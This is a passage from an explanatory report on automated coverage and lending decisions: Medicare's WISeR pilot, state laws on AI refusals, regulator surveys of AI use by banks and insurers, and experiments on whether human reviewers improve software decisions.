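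Two companies alone refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. In Texas, 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a person had reviewed them, according to Healthcare Dive, which took the figures from EFF's lawsuit and a Washington Post article. Reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that had not been approved at first. The software may have been too strict, or it may have been designed to approve only the clearest cases and refer the rest. Medicare Advantage insurers approve about 92% of requests, but those requests cover many routine services, while CMS picked the WISeR services because it doubted them.

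Neprash and Barnett published the first study of the pilot's effects in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. They used electronic health records to count procedures in the six states and elsewhere before and after the launch. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives the changes:

| Services | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
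| Steroid injections in the spine | −7% | +14% |
| Other services in the pilot | −22% | −4% |
| Services that CMS planned to include but left out | −2% | +5% |

Relative to other states, injections fell by about 15% and the other services in the pilot by about 20%. If doctors in the six states had been cutting back for some other reason, the services that CMS left out (last row) should also have fallen sharply, but they did not.

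The study doesn't show whether the patients who missed a procedure needed it. It also doesn't show how much of the fall came from software or clinicians refusing requests, and how much from doctors who didn't request approval or were still waiting for an answer. The effect was weaker in the second quarter than in the first. Doctors may have learned how to write a successful request, and some patients may have had their injections later.

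In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress first. In July the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that keeps the programme running expires on December 11. CMS may add services and regions in later years. A 2025 planning document that EFF obtained mentions cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possibilities.

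### State laws that reserve refusals for clinicians

Several states have passed laws to keep software from refusing care by itself. California's, which took effect in January 2025, is among the most detailed. It allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and that person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law also bars an insurer's AI tool from basing its result solely on data about a group, a rule that seems aimed at predictions like those of nH Predict. Washington, Texas and Arizona also forbid refusals by AI alone, according to Artificer Health's blog post *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*.

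A law that only bans AI from refusing care on its own requires very little of the human reviewer. Cigna's PxDx system might comply with such a law, because a doctor signed every refusal. California's law also requires the reviewer to consider the patient's history, which a doctor who sees only a diagnosis code has not done. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case argue that an older part of the same statute already required physicians to make these decisions themselves.

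Even California sets no minimum time for a doctor's review. Since 2026, federal rules have required many plans to decide urgent requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven days. These deadlines protect patients from long waits, but they also give insurers with too few doctors a reason to rush reviews. A minimum time would be a crude remedy, because a doctor may need only ten seconds to see that a request is for the wrong patient but more than an hour to review one for a rare cancer. A regulator could learn more from a record of which documents the doctor opened and how often doctors disagree with the software.

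A rule about who signs refusals doesn't prevent doctors from seeing the software's recommendation before they read the file, which could encourage automation bias. It also doesn't prevent employers from rewarding doctors who agree with the software. In the nH Predict case, the alleged 1% target could have shaped decisions even if a physician had signed every one.

State laws also don't protect many patients. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage coverage, which is why Tunheim dismissed some of the claims against UnitedHealth. States generally can't apply their insurance laws to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and well over half of Americans with insurance through a job are covered this way. WISeR is a federal programme, so its patients in Texas and Washington depend on the clinician review that CMS requires.

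### What Americans think of AI in coverage decisions

In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults from June 22 to 28, 2026, only 5% were open to AI making decisions on insurance claims without human review, and almost half wanted it to play no part in those decisions. Insurance Journal's *Americans Reject Use of AI for Medical and Coverage Decisions* (2026) reported the results in November.

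None of these laws would satisfy people who want AI kept out entirely. All of them let software approve care and advise the clinician who refuses it. Some respondents might accept an instant approval and object only to an automatic refusal, as insurers assume when they divide the work between software and clinicians.

Eileen Yam, the report's lead author, said that Americans want "a human in the loop doing final reviews". Americans also said they trust doctors more than health insurers to use AI in patients' interests. A medical director at Cigna is a doctor who works for the insurer, and may not be the reviewer they have in mind.

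## How common automated decisions are: surveys by regulators and researchers

Regulators have surveyed banks and insurers about what AI already decides, whereas Pew asked Americans what they would let it decide. Few firms publish automation rates, and those that do may automate more than most, so the regulators' surveys are the main evidence on the rest. These surveys usually count the firms that use AI or the systems those firms run, and seldom count decisions. A high figure can therefore mean that nearly every bank uses AI for something, without showing how many loans software approves or refuses.

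### British firms in 2026

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on October 26, is its fourth survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). According to DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded, and 86% of them used AI. Only 105 completed the full questionnaire, which had the detailed questions about AI agents.

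Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. The survey also asked what the agents may do:

| What the agents may do | Share of firms | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within rules set in advance | 46% | 48 |
| Act alone, but with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
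| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can run several kinds of agent. The 2% in the last row represents about two firms, so one more would have raised it to 3%.

An agent with limited autonomy can still decide a case without a person. If an insurer's agent refuses every claim smaller than the deductible, it is acting within rules set in advance, so the firm belongs in the second row. But few firms seem to use agents this way. The most common types help staff with office work or write code. About 16% of firms used agents to communicate with customers automatically, or 34% including firms that planned to. At most 9% used agents to approve outcomes for customers or planned to within a year, and the same was true of making payments and executing trades. Most firms in the second row must therefore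 use those agents for something else.

#### Systems from outside suppliers

Firms bought 39% of their AI systems from outside suppliers, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Of the systems they rated as high materiality, meaning a large potential effect on the business, they bought 53% from outside suppliers, up from 35% in 2024.

Firms understand the AI systems they buy less well than those they build. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of the systems they bought, compared with 77% for those they built. For bought systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and contracts, and more than half said they had difficulty checking suppliers' models. This also makes human review harder, because an underwriter who doesn't know what a bought credit model leaves out will struggle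 to tell when to override it.

#### Monitoring after launch

Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had company-wide policies or standards for AI. About half reported monitoring their systems continuously, and about half reported reviewing them periodically. A firm may test a credit model before launch because its policy requires it, but the model can become less accurate as borrowers' finances change. Without monitoring, the firm may notice only when losses rise, and losses don't show how many good borrowers it refused.

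### Why the two figures of 2% show no trend

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) had 118 respondents, including 50 UK banks and 19 insurers. Firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their uses of AI. They described 24% of those as semi-autonomous, meaning that the system could make a range of decisions alone but was designed to have human oversight of critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all uses had fully autonomous decision-making.

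The 2024 figure for full autonomy is 2% of uses and the 2026 figure is 2% of firms, so comparing them doesn't show whether full autonomy became more common.

Suppose 100 firms run ten AI systems each, and 20 of the 1,000 systems are fully autonomous. The 2024 measure, the share of systems that are fully autonomous, would be 2%. The 2026 measure, the share of firms with at least one such system, would be 20% if the 20 systems belonged to 20 different firms, but 2% if two firms ran all of them.

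The 2026 figure also covers only agents, so a bank whose credit model refuses applicants without human review would not count towards it unless it also ran a broadly autonomous agent. The two surveys had different respondents, and the regulators warn against comparing their results directly.

Percentages of systems are hard to interpret, even within one year, because they largely describe the few large firms that run so many of them. In 2026, ten firms accounted for 43% of all reported systems, while almost half of the firms reported ten or fewer systems each. Percentages of firms instead give a small lender as much weight as a bank with millions of customers.

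The mix of systems has changed too. Firms rated 16% of their systems as having high materiality in 2024 and about 7% in 2026, although the number rated that way rose. The total must therefore have more than doubled (16 ÷ 7 is about 2.3), and most of the additional systems must have been less important. Operations and IT made up about 31% of systems in 2026, up from about 22%. If firms keep adding tools that summarise meetings or help programmers, the share of AI systems that make decisions about customers could fall even while software decides more cases.

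### American insurers

The NAIC has surveyed four kinds of insurers. Groups of states ran these surveys under their powers to examine companies. The life and health surveys required selected insurers to respond, which avoids the problem that firms proud of their AI may be more likely to answer voluntary surveys.

| Insurance | Date | Insurers that use AI, plan to or are exploring it | Are generalized linear models included? |
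|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Reported March 2023 | 88% | No |
| Home | Reported August 2023 | 70% | No |
| Life | Surveyed May–June 2023 | 58% | Yes |
| Health | Surveyed November 2024–January 2025 | 92% | Yes |

Some survey percentages for AI use include firms that had no AI in use. Hilton (2023), in *NAIC survey*, reported that 88% of car insurers used AI, planned to use it or planned to explore it, but the headline shortened this to "are using". NAIC's *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* reports that of the 161 life insurers that answered the opening questions, 76 (47%) used AI, eight planned to and ten were exploring it. Counting all three groups gives 94 insurers, or 58%. The most common reason insurers gave for not using AI was that they saw no compelling business case.

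NAIC (2025) puts current use among health insurers at 84%. The comparable figure for life insurers is 47%, but the life survey took place about 18 months earlier.

The surveys also define AI differently. The car and home surveys left out generalized linear models, so a car insurer could set every price automatically with such a model and still report using no AI. The life survey included these models and still produced a much lower figure. Under a single definition, the gap between car and life insurers would be at least as wide, because either more car insurers or fewer life insurers would count as using AI.

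### Which tasks American insurers automate

For each model, the life survey asked how much it influenced the decision. "Automation" meant that nobody intervened when the model ran. "Augmentation" meant that the model suggested an answer to a person who decided, and "support" meant that it provided information without suggesting an answer. The table shows the number of models life insurers reported for each task:

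| Task | Automation | Augmentation | Support | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing policies faster | 32 | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Automated approval or denial | 29 | 11 | 4 | 10 |
| Assigning a risk class | 29 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Input into non-automated approval or denial | 11 | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| Setting pricing assumptions | 5 | 24 | 17 | 1 |

Life insurers mostly used automation for decisions about individual applicants. They kept people in charge of pricing assumptions, such as expected death rates, which affect thousands of customers at once. Insurers assign risk classes far more often than they revise these assumptions, which may explain the difference.

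The labels in the table are not fully reliable. Insurers described 11 of the 38 models used for "non-automated" decisions as automation, and said that 15 of the 54 models used for "automated" decisions only advised or informed people. Some insurers may have been describing the model's calculation and others the final decision. The survey also asked about approval and denial together, so it can't show how often software turned down applicants without human review.

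#### Health insurers

The health survey asked about approvals and refusals separately. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) gives the number of insurers that used AI to review prior authorization requests, planned to use it or were exploring its use. Michael Humphreys, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, led the NAIC's work on the survey.

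| Type of plan | Insurers offering it | AI for approvals | AI for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 76 | 52 (68%) | 9 (12%) |
| Small employer | 67 | 47 (70%) | 7 (10%) |
| Large employer | 66 | 45 (68%) | 5 (8%) |
| Student | 18 | 14 (78%) | 2 (11%) |

The pattern fits the insurers' account that software may approve care while clinicians refuse it, but a few insurers were at least considering AI for refusals too. The summary of NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* says that 12% of companies "use AI for denying prior authorizations". That count includes firms that were only planning or exploring, so the number already using it may have been smaller. Humphreys puts the share in production at 29% for prior authorization, the lowest of ten areas of work, compared with 62% for processing claims and 70% for detecting fraud.

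In individual plans, 29 insurers used, planned or were exploring automatic decisions on claims that showed no sign of fraud, and 38 reported the same for referring suspicious claims. No insurer had an AI model in production to calculate the factors in its prices.

The survey covered individual, employer and student plans but not Medicare Advantage, the programme at issue in the lawsuit over nH Predict. It therefore provides no evidence on how Medicare Advantage insurers decide when to stop paying for care.

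#### Home and car insurers

Home insurers used AI mainly to sort and investigate claims. Of the 194 insurers in *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023), 44 used it to sort incoming claims and 36 used it to assess pictures of the damage. Only two used it to set settlement amounts, and a couple were researching its use in approving or refusing claims. By contrast, 50 car insurers used AI to help determine settlements.

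By 2023, home insurers had automated decisions about whom to cover more than decisions about how much to pay for damage. About half of the underwriting models they reported ran without human intervention. Insurers used these models mainly to refuse applicants automatically, advise staff on refusals and check facts about the property. They may be more cautious about automating payments because a wrong settlement can end in a dispute with someone who has already paid premiums, while a wrong refusal may lose them only a possible sale.

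The car, home and life insurance surveys are more than three years old and predate AI agents such as those in Allianz's Project Nemo, so their figures are probably too low for 2026. None of them shows by how much.

### International surveys

CCAF's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* draws on 628 financial institutions, AI suppliers and regulators in 151 jurisdictions. The University of Cambridge's business school published it in April 2026 with partners that included the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The report describes an industry "in mid-transition", with a large gap between early adoption and full use. That is plausible, but the survey averages about four respondents per jurisdiction, and some are suppliers or regulators that don't lend or insure. It is therefore better evidence of broad differences than of practice in any one country.

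*An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, reports a similar gap in a new global survey. Around 80% of financial firms were adopting AI, but far fewer had integrated it across the institution. Those that had were mostly in advanced economies and had invested heavily.

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates insurance supervision in the EU, surveyed insurers for its 2024 report on digitalisation. Half of the non-life insurers and 24% of the life insurers in the survey already used AI. As in the American surveys, life insurers were less likely to use it than car and home insurers.

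Adoption figures can depend more on which firms are surveyed than on the year. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 in which 21% of finance and real estate firms had adopted AI. A few months earlier, the Bank of England and the FCA had found 75% adoption among the firms they surveyed. The official survey included estate agents and other property businesses, and across the economy adoption was more than twice as high among large firms as among small ones. A survey of mostly large banks will therefore produce a much higher figure than one that also includes mortgage brokers and estate agents.

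### Automated decisions that firms don't report as AI

A survey of AI can miss the oldest and most fully automated decisions in finance. The NAIC's life and health surveys excluded scorecards that "deterministically map consumer or other risk characteristics to treatments or decisions", along with tables that assign points to risk classes. Lenders have used credit scorecards this way since 1958. The surveys also distinguished AI from standard algorithms that follow fixed rules. Under that definition, Cigna's PxDx, which compares the codes on a bill with a list of approved diagnoses, might not count as AI, even though thousands of patients' claims depended on it.

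The Bank of England's 2024 definition was broader, covering computer systems that perform tasks "which previously required human intelligence". Deciding on a loan fits that description, and some firms did report simple linear models. But each firm interpreted the definition for itself, and a bank that has used the same scorecard for 20 years may not think of it as AI.

A bank might use an old scorecard and a set of written rules to decide a million card applications a year, without an employee seeing 95% of them. It might also give its staff a chatbot that summarises documents. If the bank leaves the scorecard out of its survey response, it will report one AI system, the chatbot, which only supports staff.

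The next year, the bank replaces the scorecard with a machine-learning model and keeps the same rules for referral. It now reports using an AI system that makes decisions automatically. The survey would record a large increase in automation, although software decides the same number of applications as before.

A count of AI systems also doesn't show how many people are affected. If the bank runs 20 AI systems and only the new credit model makes decisions, 5% of its systems are automated, but that one model decides 950,000 applications. Gen Re's survey of life insurers counted applications instead, which avoids this problem. A regulator could likewise ask lenders how many applications they decided last year and how many of those an employee opened before the decision.

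### Why firms may overstate human review

Firms can interpret words such as "autonomy" in different ways. CIO Dive, a trade news site, cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave the agents autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% for broad autonomy in the British survey. The samples differ, but the definitions could explain much of the gap. If "autonomy" includes any action within set rules, the comparable British figure is at least 46%.

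Firms' answers about human involvement also mostly describe how they designed their systems. A bank can report that its software supports a human decision whether a clerk confirms 240 credit scores a day or underwriters read every file and often disagree with the software. None of the published categories distinguishes these cases, because that would require data on how long reviewers spend and how often they change the result.

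Firms have legal reasons to emphasise human involvement, because the GDPR and several American states' laws on medical refusals treat a decision differently when a person makes it. A firm is unlikely to tell its regulator that the human review it relies on is a formality. The states behind the NAIC surveys agreed not to use the answers to judge insurers' compliance with the law. This weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, because the same officials supervise the insurers afterward.

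Some firms may unknowingly overstate how much their staff review automated decisions. The compliance officer who completes the questionnaire may know the written procedure but not how staff handle cases when there is a backlog. Firms that don't monitor their systems continuously are also less likely to notice that reviewers have stopped disagreeing with the software.

Firms may also overstate their automation to impress investors or customers. Life insurers described some models as automated even when the models' output fed into human decisions. No survey has checked firms' answers against reviewers' records, so it is unknown how much firms overstate or understate their automation.

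InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* describes the plan for the trial that twelve states ran in 2026. The questions in that trial still depend on what the insurer reports, but an examiner can check the answers by asking for the files, which a questionnaire alone doesn't allow.

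## What human reviewers add: experiments and field studies

Regulators' surveys count the firms that keep people involved in decisions, but they can't show whether those people improve the decisions. To find out, researchers need to compare two groups of similar cases that people handled differently, and they usually have to wait to see which loans default. A few lenders have made such comparisons possible.

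### Software against underwriters at a car lender

In 2013 a large American car lender began randomly assigning half of its loan applications to software and half to its underwriters. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams compared the results in *Rise of the Machines* (2025). About 2 million applications from some 4,000 car dealers led to roughly 140,000 loans. Lenders compete for these loans by bidding, so the software or the underwriter decided whether to bid and what interest rate to offer.

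The software's loans were 10.2% more profitable than the underwriters' and 6.8% less likely to default. For every $10,000 the lender invested, the underwriters' loans earned about $2,640 and the software's about $2,910. The underwriters' default rate was roughly 23.5%, and the software's was 1.6 percentage points lower. The software also charged 0.44 percentage points more interest, so part of the extra profit came from borrowers paying higher rates.

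On simple, low-risk loans, underwriters and software did about equally well. The software did better on complex loans, which Jansen and colleagues defined as those whose outcome is hardest to predict. Its results stayed fairly stable as loans became riskier, while the underwriters' results got much worse. Many firms let software decide the easy cases and send the hard ones to staff, which is the opposite of what this finding suggests.

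The gap between the software's loans and the underwriters' was also large just below one of the lender's limits. For high-risk borrowers, the lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value, or $12,500 on a $10,000 car. Underwriters approved an unusually large number of risky loans just below that limit, at lower interest rates than the software offered. The software's loans in this range were 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years, and their profit was 7.5 percentage points higher than the underwriters' 26.9%.

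The underwriters' pay may explain some of this. They earned an average of $41 per contract plus a quarterly bonus based on how their loans performed, according to Indarte (2021), a Wharton economist who commented on the study in slides also titled *Rise of the Machines*. An underwriter who is paid per contract has a reason to offer a risky borrower a cheap loan that just fits the rules. Indarte also asks whether complex loans are easier to manipulate. If so, the underwriters' poor results on those loans may reflect their incentives more than their ability to judge risk.

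Jansen and colleagues had no data on the applications the lender rejected, so they could not check whether people or software had refused applicants who would have repaid. Indarte doubts that the results would apply to small-business loans, where lenders may learn more from talking to the owner than from the credit file. Khoei points out that many car lenders still depend mostly on people despite the apparent benefits of automation. One possible reason is that a model trained in ordinary years can fail after a shock such as the pandemic.

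The experiment tested replacing underwriters with software, so no group of underwriters reviewed the software's answers and decided whether to change them.

### Adding what people know about the borrower

*Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) came closer to testing human review. Its lenders were suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay late and recommends a credit limit. The average supplier had more than 7,000 customers, too many to assess one by one.

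Before the experiment, some suppliers had told Credit2B that the model missed things they knew from dealing with a customer. The researchers therefore added a slider, initially set at the recommended limit, that suppliers could move up or down. For example, if the model recommended $20,000 for a shop that had just won a large contract, the supplier could raise the limit to $30,000. Half of the 428 suppliers, chosen at random, got the slider at the end of November 2018. None of the suppliers knew about the experiment.

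Suppliers with the slider departed further from the model, and their customers' credit risk fell more than that of other suppliers' customers. In a 2019 draft, Costello and colleagues traced the improvement to private customers with no public financial statements or social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference to credit risk for customers with more of a public record, because the model already had most of what the suppliers knew about them.

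The results were less clear where several suppliers competed for the same customer. In the draft, suppliers with the slider took on more credit risk in these cases but also won more orders. They may have accepted late payment to win the sale, which would count as a mistake under a model trained only to predict late payment.

The experiment covered only about the first three months after the slider appeared. Trade credit also differs from bank lending because suppliers often talk to their customers every week. Suppliers without a slider could also depart somewhat from the recommendation, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

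The two experiments suggest that reviewers help mainly by having information the software lacks. The car underwriters worked mostly from an application file and did worst when it was hardest to interpret, while the suppliers, who knew their customers, did best when the file was nearly empty.

More evidence comes from a lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang that makes loans to small businesses, typically of several hundred thousand yuan. According to *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a set of slides, its staff made all the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and AI made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, loan officers have decided again, with a recommendation from the AI. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that the officers added more profit when they used "soft" information, which doesn't appear in a credit file, and less when their own interests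 conflicted with the lender's. The officers' written comments covered matters such as the firm's prospects, support from the owner's family and the reasons for a lawsuit, according to *Discussion*, another researcher's slides on the study. Unlike the two experiments, this study did not randomly assign the use of soft information, so the loans on which officers used it may have differed in other ways.

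### Bank staff and a discriminatory model

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers correct a system that discriminates (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, about half from banking and half from human resources.

The experiment used real money. The researchers first lent 528 members of the public 100 units each, worth €4.30, which grew to 300. Borrowers could return any amount and keep the rest, and on average they returned 108. The researchers then trained two models to predict who would return the most. The "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and it favoured men and Germans. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

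Each banker saw 12 pairs of borrowers and chose one from each pair, with advice from the generic model, the fair model or neither. The bankers earned money based on how much one of their chosen borrowers had returned. The human resources staff made similar choices about whom to hire for an arithmetic task. The researchers told everyone who used the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

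The warning made no measurable difference. The conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that participants followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

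Even a small influence on each choice changes the overall result when it is always in the same direction. Participants without AI slightly favoured women. That gap disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led participants to discriminate against women and Italians.

German participants tended to prefer German applicants, and Italian participants tended to prefer Italian ones. These preferences affected their choices about equally with either model or with none, so a fair model did not cancel the reviewer's bias. Participants with AI earned no more than those without it, although most would have earned significantly more by following its advice.

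In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the participants discussed how they made such decisions at work. They saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They thought they could judge individual circumstances better than software, but they wanted clearer guidance on when to override it and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

The bankers saw the same facts as the model, so they could not add what a loan officer might learn from a payslip or a phone call. They also had little at stake. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well an experienced underwriter reviews a full application. It is better evidence against assuming that a person will notice and correct discrimination, because these professionals did not do so even after a warning.

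### Automation bias and other causes of weak review

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to approve a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. For example, a clerk may accept a monthly income of €48,000 because the system did, even though the payslip gives that figure as annual income. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that their participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

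Other reviewers have followed software much more closely. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes an experiment in which people chose between equally qualified job applicants of different races. They chose White and non-White applicants at equal rates without AI, but followed a severely biased AI's recommendations about 90% of the time. So how often people follow software depends heavily on the task and on how the software presents its advice. Explanations don't reliably help, because they tend to make reviewers more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it is correct.

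Even a reviewer with neither bias may do more harm than good if the software is already accurate. Let e be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

The table assumes that the reviewer catches half of the software's errors:

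| Software's error rate | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Share of correct decisions the reviewer can spoil before review adds errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 12.5% |
| 5% | 25 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 5 | 0.5% |

If software gets 1% of decisions wrong, a reviewer who changes one correct decision in 100 makes the results worse. This calculation counts all errors equally, but some are often more serious than others. A health insurer might accept several unnecessary scans to avoid wrongly refusing one patient cancer treatment.

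This arithmetic may help to explain the results of a review of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Combining them lowered performance where the AI was better and raised it where the AI was not. As credit models improve, then, a reviewer who once helped may start to make decisions worse.

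Working conditions can also weaken review. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn about productivity targets that reward staff for accepting the software's output quickly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or the AI's known weaknesses. Reviewers also need the right documents and permission to disagree, and the clerk who confirmed 240 credit scores a day had neither.

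Accurate software gives reviewers few errors to practise on. If the software is wrong in 1% of cases, an underwriter who checks 24 files a day will meet an error about once every four days, and people are bad at staying alert for something so rare. Reviewers also get little feedback on lending decisions. A bad approval may take a year or more to show up as a default. An underwriter can be too strict for an entire career without finding out, because applicants who are wrongly refused have no loan to repay.

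It is hard to prove afterward that automation bias affected a decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that expert testimony is the only workable way to prove it for now, partly because people often disagree about what the unbiased decision would have been. A borrower who was refused a loan and suspects that nobody really read the file would have trouble proving it in court.

### Ben Green's argument against oversight rules

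Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. The rules assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and Green found no good evidence that they can. He argued that requiring a person to check each result lets an agency defend an algorithm it could not otherwise justify. In passages that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green writes that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms" and help agencies avoid responsibility for the resulting harm.

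Green wrote about government, but a bank could use human review in the same way. It might buy a credit model with a high error rate among self-employed applicants and answer criticism by pointing to the underwriter who signs each refusal. If a refusal turned out to be wrong, the underwriter would look careless and the bank would keep using the model.

The argument is stronger for refusals than for approvals. A bank that approves bad loans loses its own money, so it has a reason to find out whether its human review works. When it wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant bears most of the harm, and the bank may never learn of the mistake.

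One reply is that people should take part in such decisions for reasons other than accuracy. *Better together* (2025) calls human involvement "a normative and political choice" that a society might keep even if machines could do the oversight. A refused borrower, for example, may want to explain their circumstances to someone who can respond. That is a reason to offer a hearing on request, but not to have a clerk silently confirm every score.

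Others reply that most review fails because firms design it badly. Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by whether it reduces harm. They would have some staff check individual cases, others look for patterns across many cases, and compliance officers enforce the rules. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clear guidance on when to override, giving reviewers data on their own results, and continuous monitoring of outcomes. In a lending experiment, reviewers who judged one pair at a time could not cancel a model's bias, but an analyst who looked at all the pairs together could see it.

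Some evidence suggests that better instructions help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports on a field experiment by Tian Lu, who studies information systems at Arizona State University. Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender encouraged them to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. Gaube and colleagues used their framework to document oversight in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other, but they did not measure whether using the framework reduced mistakes.

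Green and advocates of better-designed review agree that a reviewer's presence proves little, but they disagree about what should happen until there is better evidence. Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works. Under that rule, a lender could not start using a model and promise to improve the review later.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

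If reviewers help most with the kinds of cases that the software often gets wrong, a firm could send them only those. In the table above, a reviewer who changes 5% of correct decisions to wrong ones makes results worse when the software is wrong in 5% of cases, but improves them when it is wrong in 20%. The firm needs a way to identify the cases with the higher error rate before anyone knows the outcome.

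Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, examine two ways to do this. In selective abstention, the software withholds its prediction when it is too uncertain, and a person decides without it. In selective friction, the person sees the prediction with a yellow flag that warns of the uncertainty. Both need a measure of uncertainty, for which they use entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

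Here p is the predicted chance of default. Entropy is 0 when the prediction is certain (p is 0% or 100%) and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 50%.

This measure fits poorly with the way lenders set cut-offs. In the earlier scorecard example, the lender broke even at odds of 15 to 1, a 6.25% chance of default, where the entropy is only about 0.34. If the lender referred only applicants with an entropy above 0.9, its staff would see people with a 32% to 68% chance of default, whom it should refuse anyway, and none of the borderline applicants. A lender would do better to refer applicants near the cut-off, or those whose predictions rest on very little data.

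The amount of data matters because a reviewer can reduce only some kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the model gives two applicants a 6% chance of default. One has 20 years of credit history, and the remaining uncertainty is mostly about events nobody can foresee, such as illness. The other has one credit card, and the true risk could easily be 2% or 15%. An underwriter who asks for rent receipts can learn a lot about the second applicant but little about the first. Costello and colleagues found the same pattern among suppliers, whose judgment helped with customers who had few public records.

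Groups that lenders have often excluded tend to have thinner credit files, so a rule that refers uncertain cases will refer more of their applications. Those applicants wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues argue that such a rule could be unlawful indirect discrimination under Britain's Equality Act 2010, even if it never mentions race or sex, unless the lender can show that it is a proportionate way to reduce errors. They think friction is easier to defend because everyone goes through the same process and the officer still sees the prediction.

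Flags can also do harm, because an officer may treat a yellow flag on a good applicant as a reason to refuse, leaving the applicant worse off than with the software alone. If such refusals fall mostly on one group, the safeguard itself discriminates. Angelova and colleagues studied American judges who set bail and found that most of their overrides were no better than random or favoured people who already had an advantage. A small group of judges did beat the algorithm, but it is hard to identify them in advance. Sargeant and colleagues cite this work but describe the overrides as lenders' decisions, and loan officers may be better or worse than judges at overriding an algorithm.

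Sargeant and colleagues say it is still unclear whether friction improves lending decisions. A lender could test this by adding flags to a random half of its uncertain cases and comparing how the loans perform, much as Credit2B did with its slider.

### What a lender or insurer would have to publish

Override rates are the most obvious thing to publish, but on their own they can mislead. Suppose two lenders each review 1,000 decisions, of which the software got 50 wrong:

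| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 40 | 40 |
| Overrides that corrected an error | 30 | 10 |
| Overrides that created an error | 10 | 30 |
| Errors left after review | 30 | 70 |

Both lenders have an override rate of 4%. Lender A's reviewers removed 20 errors and Lender B's added 20. To tell them apart, outsiders would need several other records:

- how many cases software decided alone and how many staff reviewed, with approvals and refusals counted separately
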